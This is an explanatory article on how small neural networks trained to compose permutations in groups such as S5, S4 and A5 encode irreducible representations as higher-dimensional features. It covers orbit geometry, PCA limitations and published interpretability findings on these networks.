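# Higher-dimensional features in neural networks that learn non-abelian groups

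## What is an irreducible representation, and why do only non-abelian groups have large ones?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network computes its outputs by studying its weights and internal activations. Much work in the field assumes that a network stores each property of an input along a single direction of its activation space, whose coordinates are the outputs of the network's neurons. Small networks that learn algebra do not fit this assumption well. A network that learns to add numbers modulo n (the arithmetic of a clock with n hours) places the numbers on circles, each of which takes two dimensions. A network that learns to compose permutations, where the order of the steps matters, uses subspaces of three, four or more dimensions that contain no smaller nonzero subspace that every permutation maps to itself.

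Representation theory, which studies abstract operations by representing them as matrices, explains where these dimensions come from and why addition never requires more than the two dimensions of a circle.

### Groups, subgroups and cosets

A group is a set of operations that one can compose and undo. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal conditions: composition is associative, there is an identity operation that changes nothing, and every operation has an inverse. The hours of a clock form a group under addition. The six permutations of three objects form the group S3, and the 120 permutations of five objects form S5.

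The product xy means "do y first, then x". In S3, let x swap objects 1 and 2 and let y swap objects 2 and 3. Then xy sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, while yx sends 1 to 3, 3 to 2 and 2 to 1. The two products differ, so S3 is non-abelian. In an abelian group the order of composition never matters. For example, adding three hours and then five gives the same result as adding five and then three.

A subgroup is a smaller group inside a larger one. The 24 permutations in S5 that leave object 1 in place form a subgroup, because composing or undoing them still leaves object 1 in place. Any subgroup H divides the whole group into equal-sized blocks called cosets. Composing an element g with every element of H gives the coset gH. When H is the subgroup that leaves object 1 in place, gH contains exactly the permutations that send 1 to the same place as g does, so there are five cosets of 24 elements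 each, such as the set of all permutations that send 1 to 5.

Composing on the other side gives the right cosets Hg. For this subgroup they differ from the left cosets, since each right coset contains the permutations that send a particular object to 1. In an abelian group, left and right cosets always agree. In S5, as Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) note in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, they agree for only one subgroup, A5, besides the identity subgroup and S5 itself. A5 contains the 60 even permutations, which are those an even number of swaps can produce, and its other coset contains the 60 odd ones.

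### From operations to matrices

A representation assigns an invertible matrix ρ(g) to each group element g so that ρ(xy) = ρ(x)ρ(y). *Combinatorics of asymptotic representation theory* (2012) introduces the idea with an equilateral triangle centred at the origin, with corners labelled 1, 2 and 3 and corner 1 on the horizontal axis. Each permutation in S3 then corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the plane. The cycle that sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1 rotates the triangle by 120 degrees, and its matrix has rows (−1/2, −√3/2) and (√3/2, −1/2). The swap of 2 and 3 reflects the triangle in the horizontal axis, and its matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, −1).

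Machine-learning researchers also use "representation" to mean the activations with which a network encodes an input. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes the two meanings in a footnote. They are easy to confuse in this subject because a trained network's activations can contain a representation in the mathematical sense, so "activations" is the safer word for what the network holds.

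An irreducible representation, or irrep, has no smaller subspace (apart from the zero vector alone) that all its matrices map into itself. The triangle gives an irrep of S3, since a rotation by 120 degrees moves every line through its center. By Maschke's theorem, which Singh (2010) proves in *Representation Theory of Finite Groups*, every representation of a finite group over the real or complex numbers is a direct sum of irreps. In suitable coordinates, all the representation's matrices have the same pattern of blocks along the diagonal, one for each irrep in the sum, and zeros elsewhere.

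The character of a representation gives the trace of each matrix, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. For the triangle, it is 2 at the identity, −1 at the two rotations and 0 at the three reflections. Although the character keeps only the trace, it still identifies the representation up to a change of coordinates. A representation over the complex numbers is irreducible exactly when the squared absolute value of its character, averaged over the group, is 1. For the triangle, this average is (4 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0)/6 = 1, so the representation is irreducible.

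A character is largest at the identity, where it equals the dimension d. Repeating any element of a finite group often enough gives the identity, so each of the d eigenvalues of its matrix is a complex number of length one. The character is the sum of these eigenvalues, so it can equal d only if they are all 1. Chughtai and colleagues base their account of group-learning networks on this fact, because it means the trace can be used to score how close a product is to the identity.

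### Why commuting operations give only lines and circles

Let M be one of the matrices in an irrep of an abelian group, with complex entries allowed. Every square matrix has an eigenvector over the complex numbers, so Mv = λv for some nonzero vector v and number λ. Any other matrix N in the irrep commutes with M because the group is abelian, so M(Nv) = N(Mv) = λNv. This means Nv is also an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue λ. The eigenvectors for λ, together with the zero vector, therefore form a subspace that every matrix in the irrep maps into itself, and in an irrep such a subspace must be the whole space.

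M then multiplies every vector by λ, and every other matrix in the irrep also multiplies every vector by some number. This maps every line through the origin into itself, so an irreducible space can contain only one such line. Every complex irrep of an abelian group is therefore one-dimensional.

Conversely, every finite non-abelian group has at least one irrep of two or more dimensions. Any finite group acts on the space of functions defined on its elements, and in that representation different elements get different matrices. If all the irreps were one-dimensional, suitable coordinates would make all those matrices diagonal. Diagonal matrices commute, so the group would be abelian. A non-abelian group need not have a large irrep, though. The rotations and reflections of a regular polygon form a non-abelian group however many sides the polygon has, and Singh shows that its irreps never exceed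 two dimensions.

A neural network has real weights, which changes the abelian picture slightly. Consider a clock with n hours. Its complex irreps send hour x to the number e^(2πikx/n), one irrep for each frequency k from 0 to n − 1. He and colleagues point out that the frequencies of a real-valued function come in conjugate pairs, so a network cannot use frequency k without also using n − k. Together the pair spans a plane with real coordinates

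cos(2πkx/n) and sin(2πkx/n),

and adding hours rotates that plane. At frequency 1 on an ordinary clock face, adding three hours is a quarter turn. No real line survives a quarter turn, so the plane is irreducible over the real numbers even though it splits over the complex ones. A twelve-hour clock has five such planes, plus two one-dimensional irreps: the trivial one, which sends every hour to 1, and one that alternates between 1 and −1.

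Whether a representation is irreducible thus depends on which numbers one allows. Singh gives a more extreme case, in which addition modulo an odd prime p has an irrep of dimension p − 1 over the rational numbers (112 for p = 113). The irreps of S5 do not have this ambiguity, because they can all be written with real matrices and none of them splits when complex numbers are allowed.

Trained networks use the circles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the arrangement a robust regularity and cites seven earlier studies of modular addition that found it. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), each of the 512 neurons in a network trained on addition modulo 23 came to use a single frequency, and together they covered all 11 available frequencies.

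One circle would be enough in exact arithmetic, but it separates neighbours poorly. On the frequency-1 circle for addition modulo 113, if each candidate's score is the cosine of its angle from the right answer, the right answer scores 1 and the numbers on either side of it score 0.998. Higher frequencies have sharper peaks and more of them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example where the right answer is 13 and frequency 2 has a second peak half-way round, at 69.5. The network in that example combines five frequencies, and only the right answer scores well on all of them.

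Several circles together make a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut or its higher-dimensional analogue. Suppose a network stores each hour of a twelve-hour clock at frequencies 3 and 4. The frequency-3 circle has four distinct points, because hours four apart, such as 1, 5 and 9, land on the same point. The frequency-4 circle has three. A pair of positions, one on each circle, is a point on a torus in four dimensions. The twelve hours occupy all 4 × 3 = 12 possible pairs, so a point on the torus identifies the hour even though neither circle does alone.

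*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes a different torus, which requires only one frequency. Each input has its own circle, so the pair (a, b) is a point on the torus. Addition maps this point to a point on a single circle by adding the two angles.

Other finite abelian groups also have only lines and rotating planes as their real irreps. Every such group is equivalent to several clocks side by side, as He and colleagues note. If each clock has two hours, adding is bitwise XOR.

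### Where this fails for permutations

A one-dimensional irrep ρ maps each group element to a number, and numbers commute. So ρ(xy) = ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(y)ρ(x) = ρ(yx), which means ρ gives xy and yx the same value even when they are different permutations. Rotations of a plane also commute, so a network that composed permutations only by rotating circles could not tell xy from yx, however many circles it used.

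A one-dimensional irrep of S5 preserves at most whether a permutation is even or odd. It must send every product of the form xyx⁻¹y⁻¹ to 1, and these products generate A5, the group of even permutations, so it sends all 60 even permutations to 1. The only one-dimensional irreps are therefore the trivial irrep, which sends every permutation to 1, and the sign irrep, which sends even permutations to 1 and odd ones to −1.

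The triangle shows which step of the eigenvector argument fails. Over the complex numbers, the 120-degree rotation has two eigenvectors, (1, i) and (1, −i). The reflection in the horizontal axis changes the sign of the second coordinate, so it swaps them. The reflection therefore moves both of the lines that the rotation preserves, and the group as a whole preserves no line. This plane is irreducible even over the complex numbers, unlike the plane of a clock.

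### The seven irreps of S5

A finite group has as many complex irreps as it has conjugacy classes. S5 has seven classes, each containing all the permutations with a given cycle structure, such as all single swaps or all five-cycles. Singh works out the full character table, part of which follows. It has no separate column for the identity because, as *Introduction to representation theory* (2009) notes, the character at the identity is always the dimension.

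| Irrep of S5 | Dimension d | d² | Character at a swap | At a three-cycle | At a five-cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard | 4 | 16 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Standard times sign | 4 | 16 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| First five-dimensional | 5 | 25 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Second five-dimensional | 5 | 25 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Six-dimensional | 6 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

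The squares of the dimensions add up to 1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36 = 120, the number of elements in S5. The same rule holds for the complex irreps of any finite group, so we can use it to check that none is missing. S5 has no irreps of two or three dimensions, but its subgroup A5, the even permutations, has three-dimensional ones. The six-dimensional irrep of S5 splits into two of them when restricted to A5.

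The standard irrep is the easiest of the large ones to build. S5 acts on five-dimensional space by permuting the five coordinates. This action is a representation but not an irrep, because every permutation fixes the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Removing that direction leaves the four-dimensional space of vectors whose coordinates sum to zero, and the action of S5 on this space is the standard irrep.

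The four-dimensional space of vectors whose five coordinates sum to zero has no smaller nonzero subspace that is closed under all the permutations. Suppose a subspace is closed under them and contains a nonzero vector v. Since the coordinates of v sum to zero, two of them must differ, say the first and the second. Swapping those two and subtracting the result from v gives a nonzero multiple of (1, −1, 0, 0, 0), which is also in the subspace. The permutations turn this vector into every other difference of two coordinate directions, and those differences span all four dimensions, so the subspace is the whole space.

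The trace of a permutation matrix is the number of objects the permutation leaves in place, and removing the all-ones direction subtracts 1. This gives a character of 2 for a swap, which leaves three objects in place, and −1 for a five-cycle, which leaves none.

The other large irreps can be built from the standard irrep. Multiplying each of its matrices by the sign of the permutation gives the second four-dimensional irrep. Singh gets the rest from the products of two vectors in the standard space, which span a 16-dimensional representation. The antisymmetric part of this representation is the six-dimensional irrep, and the ten-dimensional symmetric part splits into the trivial irrep, the standard irrep and a five-dimensional irrep. Multiplying the five-dimensional irrep by the sign gives the second irrep of that size.

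### Four coordinates, sixteen functions

Two different numbers describe the size of the standard irrep, and it is easy to confuse them. The irrep acts on vectors with four coordinates. Its matrices, however, have 4 × 4 = 16 entries, and each entry is a number that depends on the permutation. Each entry is thus a function on the group, a list of 120 values. The functions that these entries span make up the matrix-entry space of the irrep. Schur's orthogonality relations guarantee that no entry is a combination of the others, so for an irrep of S5 with dimension d this space has d² dimensions. (Chughtai and colleagues call it "representation space".)

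Cosets give a concrete way to count the 16 dimensions. The permutations that send object 1 to object 5 form a coset. The function that equals 1 on this coset and 0 elsewhere, minus its average of 1/5, lies in the matrix-entry space of the standard irrep. There are 25 such functions, one for each choice of starting object and destination. Because each object goes to exactly one place and each place receives exactly one object, the functions satisfy nine independent linear relations, so they span a space of dimension 25 − 9 = 16.

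When group elements act on the functions in the 16-dimensional space by composition from one side only, the space splits into four copies of the standard irrep, so it is not itself an irrep of S5. The functions on S5 form a 120-dimensional space in which each irrep occurs as many times as it has dimensions, so the squares of the irreps' dimensions sum to 120. If elements act from both sides independently, the 16-dimensional space no longer splits. A network that composes two inputs has to handle both sides, so both cases matter.

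Work on modular addition did not have to distinguish the dimension of a representation from the dimension of the space its matrix entries span, because for rotations of a plane both are two over the real numbers. The plane has two coordinates, and although a rotation matrix has four entries, two are the same cosine and the other two are the same sine with opposite signs, so they span only two dimensions.

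### The training task and the network

In the group composition task, a network receives two group elements x and y and must output their product xy. Addition modulo 113 is this task for a cyclic group. S5 has 120 elements, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 input pairs, and random guessing is right 1 time in 120 on average. Chughtai and colleagues trained their main S5 network on 40% of the pairs and tested it on the rest.

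The architecture is about as simple as one can make it. The network looks up a vector for x in one table and a vector for y in another; it needs two tables because left and right inputs play different roles when order matters. A single hidden layer of neurons follows (128 of them in the main S5 experiment), and then an output layer that gives each of the 120 candidate answers a score, its logit. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, write the whole computation in one line. With slightly simpler symbols, the score of candidate z is

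score(z) = b(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) · ReLU( lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y) ),

where the sum runs over the neurons, b(z) is a constant for each candidate, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Neuron i adds a number that depends only on x to a number that depends only on y, cuts the sum off at zero, and passes the result on to each candidate with weight uᵢ(z).

Each neuron consists of three functions on the group, lᵢ, rᵢ and uᵢ, each a list of 120 numbers. Each list can be written in exactly one way as a sum of seven parts, one from each matrix-entry space. Researchers can therefore measure how much of each irrep a trained network's weights contain, much as an engineer measures the frequencies in a sound.

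Networks trained on this task show grokking, which means they fit the training pairs early but do badly on unseen pairs for a long time before improving quite suddenly. In the main S5 run of Chughtai and colleagues, the network had memorised the training pairs by about epoch 2,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but its error on unseen pairs fell sharply only between epochs 87,000 and 120,000.

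### Features and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a property of the input that a network encodes in a line or a subspace of its activations. Researchers do not agree on a definition, and Chughtai and colleagues, who treat each irrep as a feature, remark that a satisfying one is surprisingly hard to give. To find features in networks too large to analyze by hand, many researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a smaller network that learns a dictionary of directions called atoms, usually many more than the activation space has dimensions. For each activation vector, an encoder computes one number per atom, most of them zero. A decoder multiplies each atom by its number and adds up the results. Training pushes the SAE to rebuild the original vector accurately from few atoms. If the network stores each property along its own line, the atoms have a fair chance of matching the properties one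 to one, but a four-dimensional irrep has no preferred set of lines for them to match.

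## What shape does such a feature have in activation space?

S5 has 120 elements, so in a network that composes its permutations, the feature is a set of at most 120 points in the four-dimensional space of the standard irrep. A single vector determines all of these points.

### The orbit of one vector

Take a vector a in the space of an irrep ρ and let every group element act on it. The points ρ(x)a that result make up the orbit of a. Wu and colleagues found this construction in the first layer of many networks trained on S5. For a neuron that uses the standard irrep, the number computed from the left input x is, up to a scale factor,

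lᵢ(x) = bᵢ · ρ(x)a,

where the dot product measures how far the point ρ(x)a lies along a vector bᵢ. Each neuron has its own bᵢ, but they share nearly the same a. All these neurons therefore hold coordinates of one point in four-dimensional space, and across the 120 inputs their values trace out a copy of the orbit, possibly stretched. For the right input y, the neurons measure ρ(y⁻¹)a instead. That is the same orbit, except that each point now belongs to the inverse permutation.

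The permutations x and xh map to the same point if h leaves a in place, because ρ(xh)a = ρ(x)ρ(h)a = ρ(x)a. The elements that leave a in place form a subgroup H, the stabiliser of a, and each point of the orbit corresponds to one coset xH. The number of points is therefore the size of the group divided by the size of H.

When 24 permutations share a point, later layers cannot distinguish them from that point alone. A network that relied only on the standard irrep could distinguish all permutations only if no permutation except the identity fixed a.

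### Shapes in three dimensions

The standard irrep of S4, the group of 24 permutations of four objects, acts on the three-dimensional space of lists of four numbers that sum to zero. Six permutations fix the vector (3, −1, −1, −1), so its orbit has 24/6 = 4 points, the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The vector (3, 1, −1, −3) has four different coordinates, so only the identity fixes it, and its orbit has 24 points. These are the corners of a truncated octahedron, a solid with six square faces and eight hexagonal ones.

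Multiplying the standard irrep of S4 by the sign representation gives a second three-dimensional irrep, whose matrices are the rotations of a cube. Every orbit of a nonzero point under these rotations has at least six points, so none can form the four vertices of a tetrahedron.

The 60 even permutations in A5 act in three dimensions as the rotations of an icosahedron, the solid with 20 triangular faces. Five of these rotations (counting the identity) fix any given corner, so a vector pointing to a corner has an orbit of 60/5 = 12 points. Most vectors have orbits of 60 points, such as the corners of a football's pattern of pentagons and hexagons. A5 has two three-dimensional irreps. An element that turns the icosahedron by 72 degrees in one turns it by 144 degrees in the other, so both irreps give the same shapes with the labels on different points.

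| Group and irrep | Starting vector a | Size of stabiliser | Points | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4, standard | (3, −1, −1, −1) | 6 | 4 | Tetrahedron |
| S4, standard | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 4 | 6 | Octahedron |
| S4, standard | (1, 0, 0, −1) | 2 | 12 | Cuboctahedron |
| S4, standard | (3, 1, −1, −3) | 1 | 24 | Truncated octahedron |
| A5, three-dimensional | Corner of an icosahedron | 5 | 12 | Icosahedron |
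| A5, three-dimensional | Centre of a face | 3 | 20 | Dodecahedron |
| A5, three-dimensional | General vector | 1 | 60 | Varies with a |
| S5, standard | (4, −1, −1, −1, −1) | 24 | 5 | Five evenly spaced vectors |
| S5, standard | (3, 3, −2, −2, −2) | 12 | 10 | Midpoints between pairs of those five, up to scale |
| S5, standard | (4, 2, 0, −2, −4) | 1 | 120 | Permutohedron |

### Five points or 120 in four dimensions

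The standard irrep of S5 works the same way with one more coordinate. The orbit of (4, −1, −1, −1, −1) has five points, and the point for x depends only on where x sends object 1. Each of the five vectors has squared length 20, and any two have dot product −5, so the angle between them has cosine −1/4 and is about 104.5 degrees. The five points are the four-dimensional counterpart of the corners of an equilateral triangle, which are 120 degrees apart seen from the centre, and of a regular tetrahedron, which are about 109.5 degrees apart.

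The vector a = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4) gives 120 points, the corners of a four-dimensional permutohedron. The matrices preserve lengths, so the distance between the points for x and y equals the distance between a and ρ(x⁻¹y)a. Every point therefore has the same set of distances to the others.

Each point has four nearest neighbours, at a distance of 2√2, or about 2.8. The neighbours of a permutation x are the permutations that first swap objects 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, or 4 and 5, and then apply x. Swapping objects 1 and 5 before applying x moves the point by about 11.3, which is most of the way across a cloud 12.6 wide. All of these are single swaps, so which permutations are close together depends on the choice of a as well as on the group.

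A network that stored all 16 matrix entries of ρ(x) would not have this bias. In that 16-dimensional cloud, the squared distance between two points is 2(4 − χ(x⁻¹y)), where χ is the character, so every single swap moves a point a distance of 2. Chughtai and colleagues described the lookup tables of their main S5 network as having rank 16 + 1, with 16 dimensions for the matrix entries of the standard irrep and one for the sign. A single orbit needs only rank 4. Their main evidence was the share of each table's variance inside the matrix-entry space, which doesn't distinguish the two cases because the functions bᵢ · ρ(x)a also lie in that space. Some of the networks that Wu and colleagues trained were intermediate. In these, the vector a varied from neuron to neuron within a plane, which allows the cloud up to eight dimensions.

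The cloud's symmetries also give information about the group. In *Affine Symmetries of Orbit Polytopes*, Friese and Ladisch (2014) study solids whose corners are the points of an orbit. They count any linear map that sends the solid onto itself as a symmetry, even one that stretches it. For an irrep that stays irreducible over the complex numbers, such as the standard irrep of S5, they prove that a generic starting vector gives a solid with no symmetries beyond the group's own. Almost every vector is generic, but (4, 2, 0, −2, −4) is not. Reversing its coordinates negates it, so negating every point also maps the permutohedron onto itself, which gives it 240 symmetries instead of 120.

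### The tetrahedron and icosahedron in trained weights

Wu and colleagues introduced the term ρ-set for a finite set of vectors that an irrep ρ permutes among themselves. Every orbit is a ρ-set. The ρ-sets they extracted from trained networks consist of the vectors bᵢ, the directions along which neurons measure, so they differ from the cloud of inputs described above. For example, a network can have five distinct vectors bᵢ and a cloud of 120 points.

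To extract them, they first fitted each neuron's values as a combination of the irrep's matrix entries, which gives a d × d matrix of coefficients for each neuron. These matrices were close to rank one, so each is approximately the product of a column vector and a row vector, which are a and bᵢ. They then clustered the vectors bᵢ and checked that every group element maps each cluster centre almost exactly onto another centre.

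For a network trained on S4, the cluster centres were the corners of a tetrahedron, and for one trained on A5 they were the corners of an icosahedron. The architecture doesn't specify either solid. These are individual examples, though, and the paper describes the clustering as the most fragile step of its automated procedure.

The smallest ρ-set can be much larger for one irrep than for another of the same dimension:

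| Irrep of S5 | Dimension | Size of stabiliser | Vectors in the smallest ρ-set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 60 | 2 |
| Standard | 4 | 24 | 5 |
| Second five-dimensional | 5 | 20 | 6 |
| Standard times sign | 4 | 12 | 10 |
| First five-dimensional | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| Six-dimensional | 6 | 6 | 20 |

The stabilisers come from Wu and colleagues. They print 12 vectors for the first five-dimensional irrep, but its stabiliser has 12 elements, so the correct number is 120/12 = 10. The standard four-dimensional irrep gives five evenly spaced vectors. Multiplying it by the sign gives the other four-dimensional irrep, in which an odd permutation that used to fix a vector reverses it, so the set also includes the five opposite vectors.

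### Equal variance in every direction

Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to look for structure in a cloud of points, finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. Inside an irrep, the variance is the same in every direction, so PCA cannot distinguish one direction from another.

The cloud is centred at zero. Each group element only permutes its points, so it leaves their average fixed. A nonzero average would span a line on which the group acts trivially, and the only irrep that contains such a line is the trivial one. *The geometry and classification of positive frames* (2026) shows more generally that every orbit averages to zero exactly when the representation does not contain the trivial irrep.

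Now choose coordinates in which the group acts by rotations and reflections, which is always possible for a finite group. The covariance matrix of the cloud is

C = average over g of ρ(g)a (ρ(g)a)ᵀ.

The variance of the cloud along a unit vector u is uᵀCu, where C is the covariance matrix. Each ρ(h) only reshuffles the points, which leaves C unchanged, so ρ(h)Cρ(h)ᵀ = C for every h, and C commutes with every matrix of the irrep. Schur's lemma, as *Designing tight frames for quantum computing* (2026) states it, says that a matrix that commutes with the whole irrep is a multiple of the identity. The lemma in this form needs complex numbers, since the rotations of a plane commute with one another without all being multiples of the identity, but for symmetric matrices like C it also holds over the real numbers.

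*Finite tight frames and some applications* (Cotfas and Gazeau, 2008) proves this case directly. The symmetric matrix C has a real eigenvalue λ. Because C commutes with the group, the same eigenvector argument as for abelian groups gives C = λI. Comparing traces gives λ = |a|²/d, where d is the dimension.

For the five evenly spaced vectors, |a|² = 20 and d = 4, so the variance should be 5 in every direction. Along a line through one of them, one point lies at 4.47 and the other four at −1.12, so the average square is 5. Along (1, −1, 0, 0, 0), two points lie at 3.54 and −3.54 and the other three at zero, so the average square is again 5.

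PCA can therefore find the four-dimensional subspace, since the irrep contributes no variance outside it. Within the subspace, the variance is the same in every direction, so any four perpendicular axes are equally good. In a trained network, small errors in the weights determine which ones PCA returns.

However, a network does not have to use coordinates in which the group acts by rotations and reflections, because its weights can stretch the subspace. Doubling the length of one axis makes the variance along it four times as large as along the others, but the subspace still carries the same irrep. Unequal variances also arise when some group elements appear more often than others in the data.

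Equal variances do not prove irreducibility either. *Frames generated by compact group actions* (2015) considers the orbit of a list of n numbers under all permutations of its entries. The space splits into the all-ones line and the lists that sum to zero, but the orbit is equally spread about the origin in all n dimensions whenever the squared length of the sum-zero part is n − 1 times that of the all-ones part. Subtracting the mean, as PCA usually does, would expose the all-ones line there, but it does not help when the mean is already zero. For example, the 120 points of the permutohedron have variance 40/4 = 10 in each direction, and we can add a fifth coordinate equal to √10 for even permutations and −√10 for odd ones. The variance is still 10 in every direction, but the space splits into the standard irrep and the sign irrep. Equal variances therefore only suggest irreducibility, and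 testing for it also requires the group's action.

### What a plot can show

A circle from modular addition is easy to recognise because it lies in two dimensions and its labels follow a regular order. At frequency 1, the labels 0, 1, 2 and so on appear in sequence around the circle. At frequency k, each label is k places further round than the one before. Changing the input a only rotates or rescales the circle.

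When the group acts by rotations and reflections, any two-dimensional plot of the standard irrep of S5 shows exactly half the variance, because the variance is spread equally over four dimensions and the plot keeps two. For the six-dimensional irrep, it shows a third. Points can also overlap. If we plot the first two coordinates of the permutohedron, the 120 permutations fall on only 20 points, six on each. The labels don't follow a single sequence either, because each permutation has four nearest neighbours, which lie in four independent directions. Someone who plotted these activations without knowing the group could easily mistake a precise structure for a shapeless cluster.

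### Why real networks sometimes need extra dimensions

Like those of S5, the irreps of S4 and the three-dimensional irreps of A5 have real matrices, so a real-valued network needs no more dimensions than the complex irrep has. For some other groups it needs twice as many. A complex irrep belongs to one of three types, and the average of χ(g²) over the group tells them apart:

- If the average is 1, the irrep is real. Some choice of coordinates makes all its matrices real, and a network needs d dimensions.
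- If the average is 0, the irrep is complex. Its character takes values that are not real, so a real-valued network has to combine it with its complex conjugate, in 2d dimensions.
- If the average is −1, the irrep is quaternionic. Its character is real, but no choice of coordinates makes all its matrices real. The real version again has 2d dimensions, and over the complex numbers it splits into two copies of the same irrep.

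The circles of modular addition are the simplest complex case, with d = 1. He and colleagues trained a network on a larger example, the group C7⋊C3. This group has 21 elements and is generated by r, of order seven, and s, of order three, with srs⁻¹ = r². Its two three-dimensional irreps are conjugates of each other. In one of them, the character at r is (−1 + i√7)/2, which is not real. Each neuron concentrated on a single irrep together with its conjugate, as their theory predicts for real weights.

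The pair of three-dimensional irreps acts on a six-dimensional real space made up of three perpendicular planes. r rotates the planes by 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 of a full turn, like three clock circles at frequencies 1, 2 and 4. s cycles the three planes, so no single circle is closed under the group. Applying every group element to a general starting vector gives 21 points. If s fixes the starting vector, there are only 21/3 = 7 points, which span all six dimensions and are all the same distance from each other.

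The smallest group with a quaternionic irrep is Q8. Its elements are 1, −1, i, −i, j, −j, k and −k, with i² = j² = k² = −1, ij = k and ji = −k. It has one irrep of two complex dimensions, whose character χ is 2 at 1, −2 at −1 and 0 elsewhere. Two elements square to 1 and six square to −1, so the average of χ(g²) is (2 × 2 − 6 × 2)/8 = −1.

Two real dimensions are too few, because the matrices for i and j would both have to square to −1 times the identity. The only rotations or reflections of a plane that do this are the quarter turns in either direction. These commute with each other, so they can't represent i and j, which don't.

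Four real dimensions are enough for Q8. Each quaternion w + xi + yj + zk corresponds to the point (w, x, y, z), and the group acts by multiplication from the left. The orbit of 1 consists of the eight group elements themselves, which lie at distance 1 from the origin in both directions along each of the four axes. These are the corners of a 16-cell, the four-dimensional counterpart of the octahedron. Every other nonzero starting vector gives the same shape, rotated and rescaled, so in this respect Q8 is more like a clock than like S5.

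Wu and colleagues saw traces of all three types in preliminary experiments. When they wrote the irreps with real matrices, the neurons' coefficient matrices had rank of about one for real irreps, two for complex ones and four for quaternionic ones. These are the lowest nonzero ranks possible, because any combination of a complex irrep's real matrices has even rank, and any combination of a quaternionic irrep's real matrices has a rank that is a multiple of four.

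## What was found inside networks trained on S5?

In 2023 and 2024, two research groups analysed the same kind of network, trained on the same task, and disagreed about how it composes permutations. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that it multiplies representation matrices, while Stander and colleagues concluded that it tracks cosets. Most of each group's measurements fit both explanations.

### Composing permutations by multiplying matrices

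Chughtai and colleagues started from an analysis of addition modulo 113 by Nanda and colleagues (2023). That network stored sines and cosines of its inputs and combined them as in the angle-addition formulas. The sines and cosines are the entries of rotation matrices, which suggested a method that would work for any finite group. Chughtai and colleagues call it group composition via representations. For an irrep ρ, it has three steps:

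1. Look up the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy).
3. Score each candidate z by the trace of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹), which is the character χ(xyz⁻¹).

For the right answer z = xy, the element xyz⁻¹ is the identity, where every character takes its largest value. In the standard irrep of S5, only the identity permutation has the identity matrix, so no other candidate can tie. The character is the number of objects that xyz⁻¹ leaves in place, minus 1. This equals the number of objects that z and xy send to the same place, minus 1, so the score measures how far a candidate agrees with the right answer:

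| Objects that z and xy send to the same place | Candidates | Standard character | Sign character |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 45 | 0 | 1 for 15, −1 for 30 |
| 0 | 44 | −1 | 1 for 24, −1 for 20 |

The closest wrong answers are the ten that differ from xy by one swap. They all have the wrong parity, so a network can lower their scores by adding some of the sign character. Adding half of the sign character to the standard one increases the right answer's lead over them from 2 to 3. The sign character alone cannot identify the right answer, because it gives 60 candidates the same top score.

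Steps 1 and 3 are easy for a neural network. Step 1 is a table lookup. In step 3, the trace is a sum of 16 terms, each an entry of ρ(xy) times an entry of ρ(z⁻¹). The entries of ρ(z⁻¹) are constant for each candidate z, so the output weights can store them and the output layer only has to take a weighted sum. Step 2 is hard because the network must multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, using only a single layer of ReLUs.

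On a clock with n hours, the same three steps give candidate z the score 2cos(2πk(x + y − z)/n) at frequency k. Nanda and colleagues had found this same form, so their algorithm is a special case.

### How much of each irrep the weights contain

To test whether a trained network works this way, Chughtai and colleagues measured what share of its weights' squared length lies in each matrix-entry space. They found axes for each space, 16 for the standard irrep, using a QR decomposition, which turns a set of vectors into perpendicular unit vectors with the same span. They then projected the weights onto these axes to calculate the share.

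The spaces of different irreps are perpendicular, so the shares add up to 100%. Random weights would on average put d²/120 of their squared length into the space of an irrep of dimension d. The trained weights were very different:

| Weights | Standard | Sign | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, on average | 13.3% | 0.8% | 85.8% |
| Left input, trained | 93.0% | 6.95% | 0.00% |
| Right input, trained | 93.0% | 6.95% | 0.00% |
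| Output, trained | 84.5% | 9.58% | 5.96% |

Chughtai and colleagues reported a rank of 16 + 1, out of a possible 120, and these shares are the main evidence for it. However, input tables built from a single orbit would lie in the same spaces.

### What the neurons compute

After the ReLU, a neuron's activation depends on both inputs, so it is a list of 14,400 numbers, one for each pair (x, y). Chughtai and colleagues subtracted the mean from each list and projected the result onto the functions spanned by the entries of ρ(x), of ρ(y) and of ρ(xy). Of the 128 neurons, 119 were used only for the standard irrep, 7 only for the sign irrep, and 2 never fired.

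The sign neurons are simple enough to work out by hand. Write s and t for the signs of x and y, each 1 or −1. A neuron that computes ReLU(s + t) outputs 2 when both permutations are even and 0 otherwise, which is the same as

ReLU(s + t) = (1 + s + t + st)/2.

Apart from the constant, the terms s, t and st each had a measured contribution of 33.3%. The term st is the sign of the product xy.

For the standard neurons, 39.6% of the variance came from entries of ρ(x), 37.1% from entries of ρ(y) and only 11.3% from entries of ρ(xy). The other 12% fitted none of the three. Chughtai and colleagues suspected this residual was a by-product of approximating multiplication with ReLUs.

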